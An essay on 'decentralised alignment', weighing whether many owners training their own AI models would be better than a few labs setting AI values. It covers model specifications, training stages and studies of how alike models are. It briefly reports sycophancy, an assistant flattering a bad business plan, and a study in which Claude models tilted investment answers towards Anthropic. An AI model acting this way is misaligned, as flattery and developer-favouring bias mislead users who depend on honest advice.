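# Decentralised alignment: could AI systems shaped by many owners keep a few labs from setting the values of AI?

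## How AI systems get their values, and who decides them

Decentralised alignment is an arrangement in which many owners each train their own AI systems to follow the values they choose, and no single rulebook governs all of them. The term comes from *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026. Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the values that somebody intends it to have, and at present a few companies choose most of those values. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each publish a long alignment specification, which sets out the rules and values they train their models to follow, and offer the trained models to the public. Microsoft published its own specification in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

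But a specification is only one influence on a model. A model acquires values at several stages, from the first training run to the moment someone types a question, and different people control those stages.

### From text to assistant

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a very large set of numbers called weights, which determine what the model does with any input. The weights are random until pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the weights so that the token that came next would have had a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50 per cent and 4.6 for a probability of 1 per cent. After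 training on many billions of tokens, the developer has what is called a base model.

A base model can continue almost any text, such as a recipe, a sermon or an insult, but it has no consistent manner and is not yet an assistant. The developer alone decides which text to train it on and what to filter out. Most of a model's knowledge and ability comes from this stage, called pretraining, and Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that values come from it too. On the account they adopt, a base model learns to imitate the many kinds of speaker in its training text, and later training builds an assistant from those speakers, including their values.

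They tested the idea by pretraining several versions of the same model, the largest with 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens of text. For some versions, another AI model added short first-person reflections, based on a list of principles, to about a tenth of the documents from the start of pretraining. Another version saw the same reflections only near the end of pretraining, and others never saw them. All the versions then went through identical post-training. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while all the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The early models also took the risky option less often than the model that saw the reflections late. The gap was about 4 percentage points in a smaller trial and 19 in the larger one. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and two sizes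 are weak evidence of a trend. Still, the result suggests that whoever chooses the pretraining text is also choosing values.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a chosen character. The developer usually starts by collecting requests, pairing each with a good answer, and training the model to predict the answers. Minder and colleagues used 300,000 such pairs, of which nine in ten involved ordinary requests and the rest concerned safety. They gave the list of principles to Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it write the answers instead of hiring people. Training one model on the outputs of another, called distillation, saves a great deal of human labour.

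Training by preference usually follows. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a judge picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a scoring program, then adjusts the model's weights towards answers that score well. The judge may be a person with a page of instructions or another AI model with a list of principles. Either way, the result depends heavily on who wrote the instructions. At Anthropic, a staff team does that work. On its page, *Alignment*, the team describes its job as building the training methods and data and trying to implement the "ideal" persona for Claude. Customers influence this stage only through whatever feedback the developer chooses to collect and use.

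After training, the model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and they steer it through instructions. A business that builds a product on the model writes a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before each conversation. The user adds requests and perhaps some stored preferences. Both kinds of instruction steer the current conversation, but how much they can change depends on what the developer trained the model to accept.

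Fine-tuning goes further, because it changes a model's weights by training it more on a smaller set of data. Who can do it depends on who holds the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private and sell access. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026 (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*), people who liked the model could not keep using it there. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them, retrain them and keep the old copy for as long as they like. Minder and colleagues released their models this way. The owner of a system is whoever controls its weights and training, which is often not the person who talks to it.

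### Two specifications

The current version of OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has regrouped the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them; businesses that build applications, called "developers" by OpenAI, direct those applications within the boundaries; and users direct the model's work, subject to the boundaries and the developers' directions.

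OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a ranking called the chain of command. Every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level wins in a conflict. The top level consists of hard rules that neither a business nor a user can lift. These are mostly prohibitions, such as those against breaking the law or contributing to catastrophes or physical harm. Helping a user make a bomb, for example, would break one of these rules.

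Defaults rank below them and apply until someone asks for something else. The Spec has a default against abusive language, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. A hint in the conversation is enough to change the default tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI's reason is that a change in factual stance should be visible to the person who wanted it.

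Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged in October. But OpenAI did lower the rank of one rule for everyone who uses its models. The rule requires a model to control side effects, which are the things it alters or damages while completing a task. It used to have the highest rank, but users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he passes on another AI model's opinion that it makes little difference in practice.

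OpenAI's employees write the rules for its models. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from across the company's departments approves the final wording. OpenAI also invites public comment and credits it with many revisions. The company is aware of the objection that this gives it too much moral power. It does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because a model that obeyed or refused according to OpenAI's view of the social good would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a fair point, and the chain of command leaves many choices to users. But somebody still has to decide which rules users can't override and what the defaults are, and a default applies to everyone who never thinks to change it.

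Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced its current form in January 2026, which gives reasons at length alongside instructions. Anthropic treats *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on what Claude should be, and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Anthropic writes the constitution chiefly for Claude, while OpenAI writes the Spec chiefly for human readers. Mowshowitz also sees a difference in philosophy, with OpenAI using rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened it.

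Anthropic's text of January 2026 also divides control into layers. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, businesses can adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further as far as the business allows. A few prohibitions, such as the ban on helping to make mass-casualty weapons, apply whatever anyone says. A business may limit what Claude does for its users but may not use Claude against them.

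Many people inside and outside Anthropic contributed to its constitution for Claude, as did several Claude models. The constitution applies only to the general-access models. Anthropic says it also has specialised models that do not fully fit the document, so even a single company does not use one document for all its models. Anthropic has also given up its copyright in the text, so another owner could train a model on it or on a heavily rewritten version.

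Both companies admit that their models fall short of what they wrote. OpenAI explains that training lags behind revisions of the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to behave in unintended ways in a new setting. As a result, models end up with some character traits that nobody chose.

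### Three places to set a value

Suppose a credit union serves a town where relatives share the cost of large events, and it wants an AI assistant for its members. A member asks whether she should borrow £8,000 for her daughter's wedding. A general-purpose assistant might well treat the wedding as discretionary spending and suggest a smaller party, which the credit union's counsellors would not do.

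The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. The credit union adds a standing instruction to treat family obligations as real obligations, and the assistant now takes the wedding as settled and works out what repayments the member could afford. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the instruction has to be included every time, and it competes with everything the developer trained into the model.

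The credit union could also put the value in the model's weights by fine-tuning an open-weight model on a few thousand answers that its own counsellors have written. The model would then need no instruction about family. Its replies would include a question about which relatives are contributing, because the counsellors always ask that. If the training has gone well, the model would respond similarly to a question about a nephew's school fees, although nobody wrote a rule about them.

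The counsellors' answers do not settle what a normal wedding costs or how shameful it is to be in debt, so the base model fills such gaps from its pretraining text. If most of what that text contained about weddings and loans came from American personal-finance columns, the advice on those points will drift towards what the columns say. To change this, the credit union would have to pretrain a model on text of its own choosing, which is far beyond its means.

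Experiments can test how deeply the first two remedies change a model. Thinking Machines holds that a prompt alone changes a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits, and much of the case for owners training their own weights depends on that claim.

### Values and voice

A model's character is the set of stable values, traits and manner of speaking that it shows across situations, though its style can still vary. Minder and colleagues give the example of a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends but keeps the same values. The credit union could have its assistant answer in dialect, in two sentences, or with jokes. If the assistant still steered the member away from the loan for the same reasons, only its voice would have changed.

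One way to tell new values from a new voice is to test which value a model favours when two conflict. Minder and colleagues did this with dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report the fraud, which favours truthfulness, or hide it so that patients keep the drug, which favours care. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two options in many such dilemmas, then ranked 16 values using the Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players. The ranking should change substantially only if the model's values have changed, not just its voice. But two-option dilemmas differ from real work, and a model's ranking may not predict what it does with a bank account or a patient's file.

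In practice, style is hard to separate from values. In October OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style, on the principle that style should adapt to what people prefer. It also removed sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious", and Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity was never a matter of style. On the day the new Spec came out, OpenAI adjusted GPT-6 for people on its free and cheapest plans to make replies shorter and less flattering, while subscribers to more expensive plans kept the main model unchanged. The length of replies is a matter of style, but flattery is harder to classify, since an assistant that praises a bad business plan has put the user's pleasure ahead of the truth. For these models, the developer decides whether flattery counts as style or values, and that decision determines how easily users can switch it on or off.

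LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it makes no sense to ask whether a system is aligned without saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. LaCroix borrows two terms from economics: a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out but may not serve the principal's interests. An AI system has many possible principals, including the company that built it, the business that deploys it, the user, and people who never use it but are affected by its decisions. It can work accurately and openly and still be misaligned for some principals because it pursues the goals of other principals. LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a governance problem.

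If the credit union trains its own model, it gains a say over the assistant's values, and the advice may suit the town better. But the member with a wedding to pay for still has not chosen those values, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is now checking them. Must one body's choices reach everyone, and what would change if they did not?

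## The argument for AI systems shaped by their owners

Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, answers that one body's choices need not reach everyone, and that people would be better off if they didn't. Most of the company's essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, is about who holds the knowledge that businesses run on, and how AI can use it without replacing the people who have it. The passage on alignment is only six paragraphs long and borrows heavily from the earlier discussion.

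### Five premises

The essay is a manifesto without numbered steps, but its case for decentralised alignment rests on five premises.

1. Values are dispersed. Like practical know-how, they exist in the heads of individual people, and nobody can gather them in one place or average them without losing much of what people care about.
2. One place that sets everyone's values is a source of power, and somebody can capture it, however well its present managers run it.
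3. Each lab trains its next flagship model with its last one, which produces training data and scores answers. The old model's traits carry over, and every user gets the same inherited character.
4. An owner's values have to be in the weights, because prompts don't reach a model's deeper habits, and a central model that a prompt could change deeply would be easy to attack.
5. AIs that differ, compete and learn from each other will be better aligned, taken together, than AIs that all follow one specification.

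These premises support different conclusions. The first is mainly about fairness, because if values differ and resist averaging, a single specification favours the people whose values match it. The second is about limits on power. It would hold even if everyone agreed about everything, because whoever captured the lab could retrain its models to serve somebody else. The third supports fairness, since a lab's users cannot opt out of the inherited character, and also progress, since models that keep learning from their predecessors may stop producing anything new. The fifth is mainly about progress. Thinking Machines compares a single specification unfavourably with free speech and free markets, where new ideas and products appear and compete.

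The fourth premise doesn't support any of these conclusions by itself, but it connects them to a remedy. Someone could accept that many people should decide what values AI has and still think that prompts are enough, in which case the credit union would need only a paragraph of instructions and no training.

The conclusions also support different arrangements in practice. Someone who fears capture might accept a dozen rival labs under strict supervision, even if all twelve trained their models on the same values, while someone who cares about fairness might accept a single lab if its model adapted to each user. Thinking Machines wants fairness, limits on power and progress together, and its case depends most on the fifth premise, which has the least support. Apart from the comparison with markets, the essay gives little reason to think that many differing AIs would behave well. It does acknowledge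 the danger, citing the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 remark that the useful and harmful sides of technology lie too close together to separate. The company responds by promising to research safer models without taking ownership away.

Thinking Machines also sells the remedy it proposes. Its main service, Tinker, lets customers train open-weight models on their own data using the company's computers. According to Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the first customers were AI researchers, and business customers have since led the company to focus more on speed and security. Five days after the essay, the company released the weights of its first model so that people could "make it their own", as Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) puts it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) described the release as a bet that businesses want AI they can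 customise and not just rent from a few labs. The company released a successor in November. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), reported that the company had worked especially on how well the new model responds to custom training. In one company demonstration, the new model fine-tuned a small Qwen model by itself in a little over four hours, for $426.

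None of this makes the premises false, and Thinking Machines is open about expecting to profit when customers make the most of what sets them apart. But that interest is a reason to examine the fourth premise most closely, because it goes from a complaint about power to a demand for fine-tuning. It is also a reason to notice how easily the essay moves between individuals and organisations, since the first premise is about the values of individual people and many of the customers are companies.

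### Does an argument about knowledge work for values?

Thinking Machines supports the first premise with an analogy. A chef working on a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging her shelves both use know-how that outsiders can't easily read, that changes with every day's results and that would be of limited use in a different kitchen or shop. The essay traces this picture to two older works and claims that values are like know-how in these ways.

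The economist Friedrich Hayek published *The Use of Knowledge in Society* in 1945, during a long dispute over whether a central authority could plan an economy. He argued that much of the knowledge a planner would need is about particular circumstances of time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and quickly goes out of date. Markets cope with this through prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know about the mine, but they only need to look at the price.

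Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, almost nobody can explain how they pick a familiar face out of a crowd. This creates a different obstacle for a planner, because some knowledge would not reach them even if the people who had it wanted to share it.

Part of this does apply to values, as Hayek himself had argued. In the 1945 essay he described the economic problem as making the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". A year earlier, in *The Road to Serfdom*, he had argued that a full central plan would require a complete ranking of human values and that no such ranking exists. For example, nobody at OpenAI knows how the credit union's members rank a daughter's wedding against a new roof. The members themselves might struggle to say until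 they had to choose between the two.

Polanyi's half of the analogy holds up less well, because a model can learn from examples. The counsellors who write several thousand answers for fine-tuning never have to state the rule they follow. If that works for the credit union, it would work for a central lab that had the same answers. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a blog post about whether any human work is safe from AI, describes the general method, which is to pay enough people to let you record them doing a task, then put the recordings into the next training run. On this view, the main obstacles to a lab getting local knowledge are that the knowledge keeps changing and that its holders may refuse to share it. Both are serious, but a rich company can spend money on them. Thinking Machines partly concedes that centralisation could succeed when it warns that a lab with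 one model for every customer gains by absorbing what makes each of them distinct.

People can also disagree about values when they agree on every fact. If two shopkeepers disagree about how many umbrellas will sell tomorrow, they can wait and see, and the average of their forecasts may well be more accurate than either one. But if two borrowers disagree about whether family comes before savings, averaging their views may produce a position that neither can accept. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), a paper on combining many people's values by computer, takes up a concern from earlier research that people may cluster around several different points of agreement, and that a single consensus might represent none of them. As far as averaging is concerned, then, the premise is stronger for values than it was for knowledge.

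The argument is much weaker on coordination. Hayek observed that knowledge is scattered, but he also explained how prices let people with different knowledge fit their plans together. This works because a manufacturer can respond to a price change without needing to know what caused it. It is unclear what would do the same for values.

In a market for AI systems, customers would drop assistants whose values they disliked, and owners would train better ones. But a market gives the most weight to people with the most money, and none to people who are affected without being customers. Someone whose loan application is rejected by an AI system, for example, usually didn't choose that system. Negotiation is another possibility. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* describes a method that sorts people into groups as it combines their values, producing several agreed value systems without a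 central computer that holds everyone's data. But when two of those groups have to share a decision, someone still has to find a settlement between them. LaCroix would leave such conflicts to institutions, meaning continuing procedures that determine whose objectives count and let affected communities contest the result. That is surely right, but institutions such as courts and elections are slow and, unlike prices, require people to argue about reasons.

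How much this matters depends on the decision. A family's decision to borrow for a wedding mostly concerns that family, so it needs little coordination and the case for local values is good. But a town's decision about whether its AI systems should favour cheap water or a full river affects everybody downstream. The first premise implies only that people will disagree about the river.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) stresses the further difficulty that values vary between groups, change over time and may themselves change under the influence of AI. This counts against a frozen specification, but it counts equally against a credit union that fine-tunes a model once and leaves it alone for five years. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the fault lies in closing a specification to revision, and accepts that one which stays open to change can work as a form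 of government. A central lab could therefore meet this objection by revising its specification often and listening well. The essay complains that AI models are "trained in a handful of places and then frozen", but having many owners addresses only the concentration of training, not the freezing.

### Sixty borrowers and forty

Suppose the credit union has 100 borrowers. Sixty want the assistant to tell them plainly what to do, while forty want it to list the options and their costs without making a recommendation.

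With one system, the natural choice is to give recommendations, which satisfies 60 people. A system that matched the borrowers' split by randomly choosing to give recommendations 60 per cent of the time would satisfy fewer. The 60 would get what they wanted 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 would get it 40 per cent of the time, so on an average day 36 + 16 = 52 people would be satisfied.

Training by preference tends to favour the majority even more than these figures suggest. Suppose the developer picks judges at random from the borrowers, so the recommending answer wins 60 per cent of comparisons. A standard scoring method gives that answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the model towards high scores, with a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. If the penalty has strength β and the model began with no preference, the odds of a recommendation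 settle at 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β at 1, the model recommends 60 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so it recommends 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of the borrowers prefer the other answer.

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, describe this narrowing as a known effect of training on human preferences, which makes a model's outputs less varied and closer to the tastes of whichever group supplied the data. They also note that OpenAI's 2022 paper on the method described aligning one system to everyone's preferences at once as impossible.

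The assistant might compromise by laying out the options and finishing with a tentative suggestion, halfway between the two styles. If each person's satisfaction falls in proportion to the distance from what they wanted, everyone is half satisfied, for a total of 50, compared with 60 if the majority gets its way. But if people hardly mind small departures and strongly dislike large ones, the compromise can come out ahead. If satisfaction is one minus the square of the distance, for example, everyone is at 0.75, for a total of 75. So the claim that values don't average out is true of some values and false of others. A compromise probably works for tone and length, but it doesn't work for deciding whether to keep a secret from someone's husband.

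If the borrowers have two systems, one for each style, and each person can choose between them, all 100 are satisfied. This result makes decentralised alignment attractive, but it doesn't show that anyone besides the original developer has to own the systems. One company could run both. A single model could also ask each borrower at the start which style she prefers, and if it followed the answer reliably, it would satisfy all 100 too. The case for separate ownership therefore requires another premise, either that prompts can't change the value in question or that nobody should trust one company with all the systems.

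Separate owners can also end up with the same kind of model. Suppose the borrowers are split between two credit unions with 50 members each, and each trains a model for its own majority. If both have 30 members who want recommendations and 20 who don't, both will train a model that gives recommendations, and 60 borrowers will again get the kind they want. If one has 45 who want recommendations and 5 who don't, while the other has 15 and 35, the total rises to 45 + 35 = 80. Having more owners helps to the extent that people served by the same owner also share values. That is plausible for a monastery but much less so for a large employer, whose staff disagree about most things and did not join because of its views on advice.

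The count leaves out everyone who isn't a borrower. If forty members wanted help hiding their debts from their families, a second system would satisfy all 100 members but harm those families.

### What counts as decentralised alignment

The phrase "decentralised alignment" is slightly older than the essay. Envisioning's *Decentralized Alignment* (2026), a glossary entry from a technology research institute, credits Thinking Machines with introducing it. But Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) had used it as a section heading in *Positive Alignment* in May, and Peter and Devlin had argued for decentralising alignment the year before. The team behind *Positive Alignment* includes people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea has supporters inside the companies it would weaken. *Positive Alignment* uses the phrase more broadly, to mean many legitimate centres of oversight,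 with varied base models and intermediary institutions that adapt them for different communities. That would include owners who train their own weights, but also add-on layers for a lab's private model.

The narrower sense of decentralised alignment, in which many owners train their own systems and no single specification governs them all, is the one worth testing because its claim is definite. It describes a population of systems, so one retrained model can contribute to it but isn't enough on its own. It is also a matter of degree. Every system could be required to keep to a short list of limits, as long as the list leaves most values open. Decentralised alignment in this sense doesn't guarantee that the owners' values will be good.

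Pluralistic alignment, the most closely related idea, makes a single model represent or adapt to many people's values while its developer keeps control. The model that asks each borrower what style she prefers is an example. Users may sometimes see no difference between such a model and one trained for them, but the developer can change its mind and withdraw the option from everyone at once.

Public input to one specification widens the group that advises the developer. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, worked with Anthropic to recruit about 1,000 Americans, who drafted and voted on principles for a model. Anthropic then trained a model on the result, and Laukkonen and colleagues report that it showed less social bias and performed as well as before on standard tests. OpenAI later surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed parts of the Model Spec where respondents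 disagreed with it, though it turned down some requests, including one for custom political content. But Peter and Devlin note that Anthropic carried just one of the publicly chosen principles into its later models, even though it acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own. They call this kind of participation consultative, meaning that the public supplies opinions and the company decides what to do with them.

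Decentralised computing concerns where calculations happen. A developer could train a model on computers in twenty countries and run it on a billion phones, all with one set of values. Open weights come closer to decentralised alignment because they let other people become owners, but unaltered copies of an open-weight model all have the character its developer gave them. Competition between labs lets customers choose among specifications but not write one. Five labs are too few to count as many owners and five thousand would be enough, but there is no obvious threshold between them.

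Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model and retrains it. If it trains the model only on drug names and the layout of local forms, it adds knowledge and leaves the model's values roughly unchanged. If it also trains the model to give patients a bad prognosis directly when their families would prefer silence, it has set a value, and the model counts as shaped by its owner. But the owner is the hospital, and the patients are users. A patient who would rather hear such news from her son has no more control over the weights than she had over OpenAI's, although she can complain to hospital staff in person. If the hospital had paid a lab to fine-tune a private model, the lab would have kept the weights, and the hospital would be a customer with unusual privileges rather than an owner.

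A state that trains a model to censor also fits the definition of decentralised alignment, at least when seen from abroad, because it is one more owner with its own values and the definition doesn't require those values to be liberal. Inside the country, alignment is decentralised only if others may train models differently. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that Chinese law requires generative AI to conform to core socialist values as the Communist Party sets them. Hundreds of Chinese companies may own and train their models, but they all answer to a single authority on the subjects the law covers. Alignment could thus be decentralised across countries while each government controls it at home, which would do little to help dissidents.

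A system with eight preset personalities is not shaped by its owners, because the lab wrote all eight, keeps the weights and can delete any of the personalities at any time. The lab would have the same control if it offered eight hundred presets, although the product would be more varied.

### If AI no longer needs people

Nikola Jurkovic, an AI researcher, objects that the essay assumes people will still be necessary once AI far exceeds them. Most of the essay relies on this assumption. If human judgement makes AI more useful, organisations that develop their own people and models should have an advantage over those that rent a standard system. But if AI becomes better than people at everything, including judgement, human contributions can at best delay the loss of that advantage.

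Thinking Machines accepts that AI can advance rapidly on its own in chess and mathematics, because the goal in those fields is fixed and easy to express and no relevant knowledge is hidden from the machine. In other fields, it argues, intelligence alone is not enough. Its chief example from industry is Toyota, which put expert craftsmen back on a highly automated production line in 2014 so that they could develop the knowledge to improve the machines. But those machines could not study their own work and propose changes, so the example is weak evidence about AI that can. Less knowledge is also hidden from AI each time a company records how its staff do their jobs. theahura takes the objection to its conclusion, arguing that if AI can do everything a human can do, but better, it is almost a tautology that no jobs are left.

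That goes too far, since some couples will want a human to marry them however well a machine could conduct the service. Narayanan (2026), a Princeton computer scientist, gives a more general reply in his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* He argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that jobs will change radically as people adapt. This helps Thinking Machines for as long as it is true. But he says his framework applies only if there is no sharp break, for instance from AI systems that build better AI systems, so it does not rule out Jurkovic's scenario.

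The best reply is to give up the economic claim and argue that people can be needed because the decision is theirs to make, not only because their work is useful. An AI system might predict better than the mother whether she will regret borrowing £8,000, but it would still be her daughter's wedding and her debt. Thinking Machines makes the same point when it insists that it is up to people to decide what AI should do, and this could remain true even if AI were more intelligent than people. Jurkovic's objection therefore doesn't defeat the fairness argument, but if AI does come to exceed people in every area, it does defeat the claim that human participation makes AI more capable.

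To support its argument about power, Thinking Machines cites *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), in which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after people partly because they depend on people's work. If they no longer need that work, they lose that reason to care about people. This is what happens in Jurkovic's scenario, so the scenario makes the second premise more urgent but weakens the remedy. Owning a carefully trained model gives a credit union some leverage as long as its counsellors know things that a lab's system does not. After that, the value of ownership would depend on the law, and the credit union would rely on governments to enforce its rights at a time when those governments had less need of its members.

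## How alike today's AI systems are

The argument for many owners assumes that today's AI systems are alike, which could mean several things. Suppose two credit unions each offer their members an AI assistant. The assistants might use the same stock phrases but give opposite advice about a wedding loan. They might word their advice differently but share an opinion, such as that family comes before savings. They might make the same error, such as misreading the same clause in a loan agreement. Or they might share only a supplier, in which case a fault or policy change at that company would affect both at the same time.

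AI systems can share opinions, suppliers or errors without sharing the other two. Fairness depends mostly on whether they share opinions, and limits on power depend mostly on whether they share suppliers. Shared errors affect whether many different AIs would catch each other's mistakes.

### Similar wording

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected real requests that have no single right answer, such as for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each. They then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and measured how similar each pair of embeddings was. Identical answers score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

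When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. For pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a range of phone cases both included the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

These scores need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs respond to different requests, and answers on the same topic will score higher. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed many of the same answers against a stricter baseline, using pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72,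 so an average of 0.75 between two labs' models is little evidence that their answers share ideas. Some likeness remained, since 61 per cent of the original study's pairs scored above 0.8, even at a setting meant to increase variety, compared with 20 to 32 per cent of the different-idea pairs.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river, down from 90.2 per cent in the answers they had from the original study. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have been comparing it to a river since Heraclitus. Only a comparison with human answers could show whether the models' ideas are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues began to collect human answers, but left them out because they suspected that most of the participants had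 used AI. A study by Wenger and Kenett provides some evidence that the models are less varied. According to Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, it found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

Some of this sameness is only a default, and an owner can get some variety without training the model, at least for metaphors. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could classify. When the prompt told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, that share fell to about 35 per cent, although the number of distinct ideas hardly changed.

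### Similar opinions

The labs' models do differ when values conflict. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user preparing for a board meeting wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. On more than 70,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility and Gemini models tended to prioritise emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok leaned towards efficiency.

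The researchers designed these requests to provoke disagreement, so the totals don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use. Still, the finding counts against the view that the big labs' models all have the same character. One of the researchers works at Thinking Machines.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, put 50 medical dilemmas once to each of 25 physicians and ten times to each of 12 models. Each dilemma had two defensible options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against her will or discharging her. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of cases, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians.

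Different models consistently favoured different priorities, though. The researchers estimated from the models' choices how much weight each gave to the patient's wishes, the patient's good, avoiding harm, and justice. These weights varied a good deal between models and mostly fell within the range found among the physicians. Patients who consulted twelve different models would therefore hear a range of views, as they would from twelve doctors, but if they all consulted the same model, they would nearly always hear the same view. This would remain true even if the labs' models differed more, because the narrowness comes from many people relying on a single system.

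Other studies also find that models favour similar values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google on everyday dilemmas from four advice forums. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection in every forum. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models' values with several typical human profiles and found that most leading models were closest to the same extreme profile.

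*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) examined how ten models' priorities changed when the questions moved from abstract statements to concrete conflicts. On average across ten values, 7.8 of the ten models shifted in the same direction. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the average majority would be about 6.2 if each model's direction were a coin toss.

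These results can all be true. Models may differ from the public in the same direction and still disagree with each other on hard choices, much as members of one profession do. They can also have biases that a user of one model would struggle to notice. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that Claude models, when asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, gave lower probabilities if the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than if the investment was in OpenAI. Comparing answers with another lab's model might reveal this bias, but someone with access only to Claude couldn't make that comparison.

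### Shared errors

Models can agree because they are right, so agreement isn't a fault in itself. Two models that name Paris as the capital of France are both correct, and two assistants that advise against borrowing at 40 per cent interest may both be giving good advice. One way to exclude such cases is to look only at wrong answers, because the truth can't explain why two models make the same mistake.

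Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice tests to measure how often AI models make the same mistakes. In one test, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another test, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

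But random picking is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who don't know the capital of Australia tend to guess Sydney and hardly ever Perth. Models may also fail on the same questions just because the questions are hard. To test this second possibility, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models, each with others of similar ability from different developers, and subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The remaining similarity was greater among more capable models but only slightly greater on hard questions than on easy ones, so difficulty explains little of the increase with capability.

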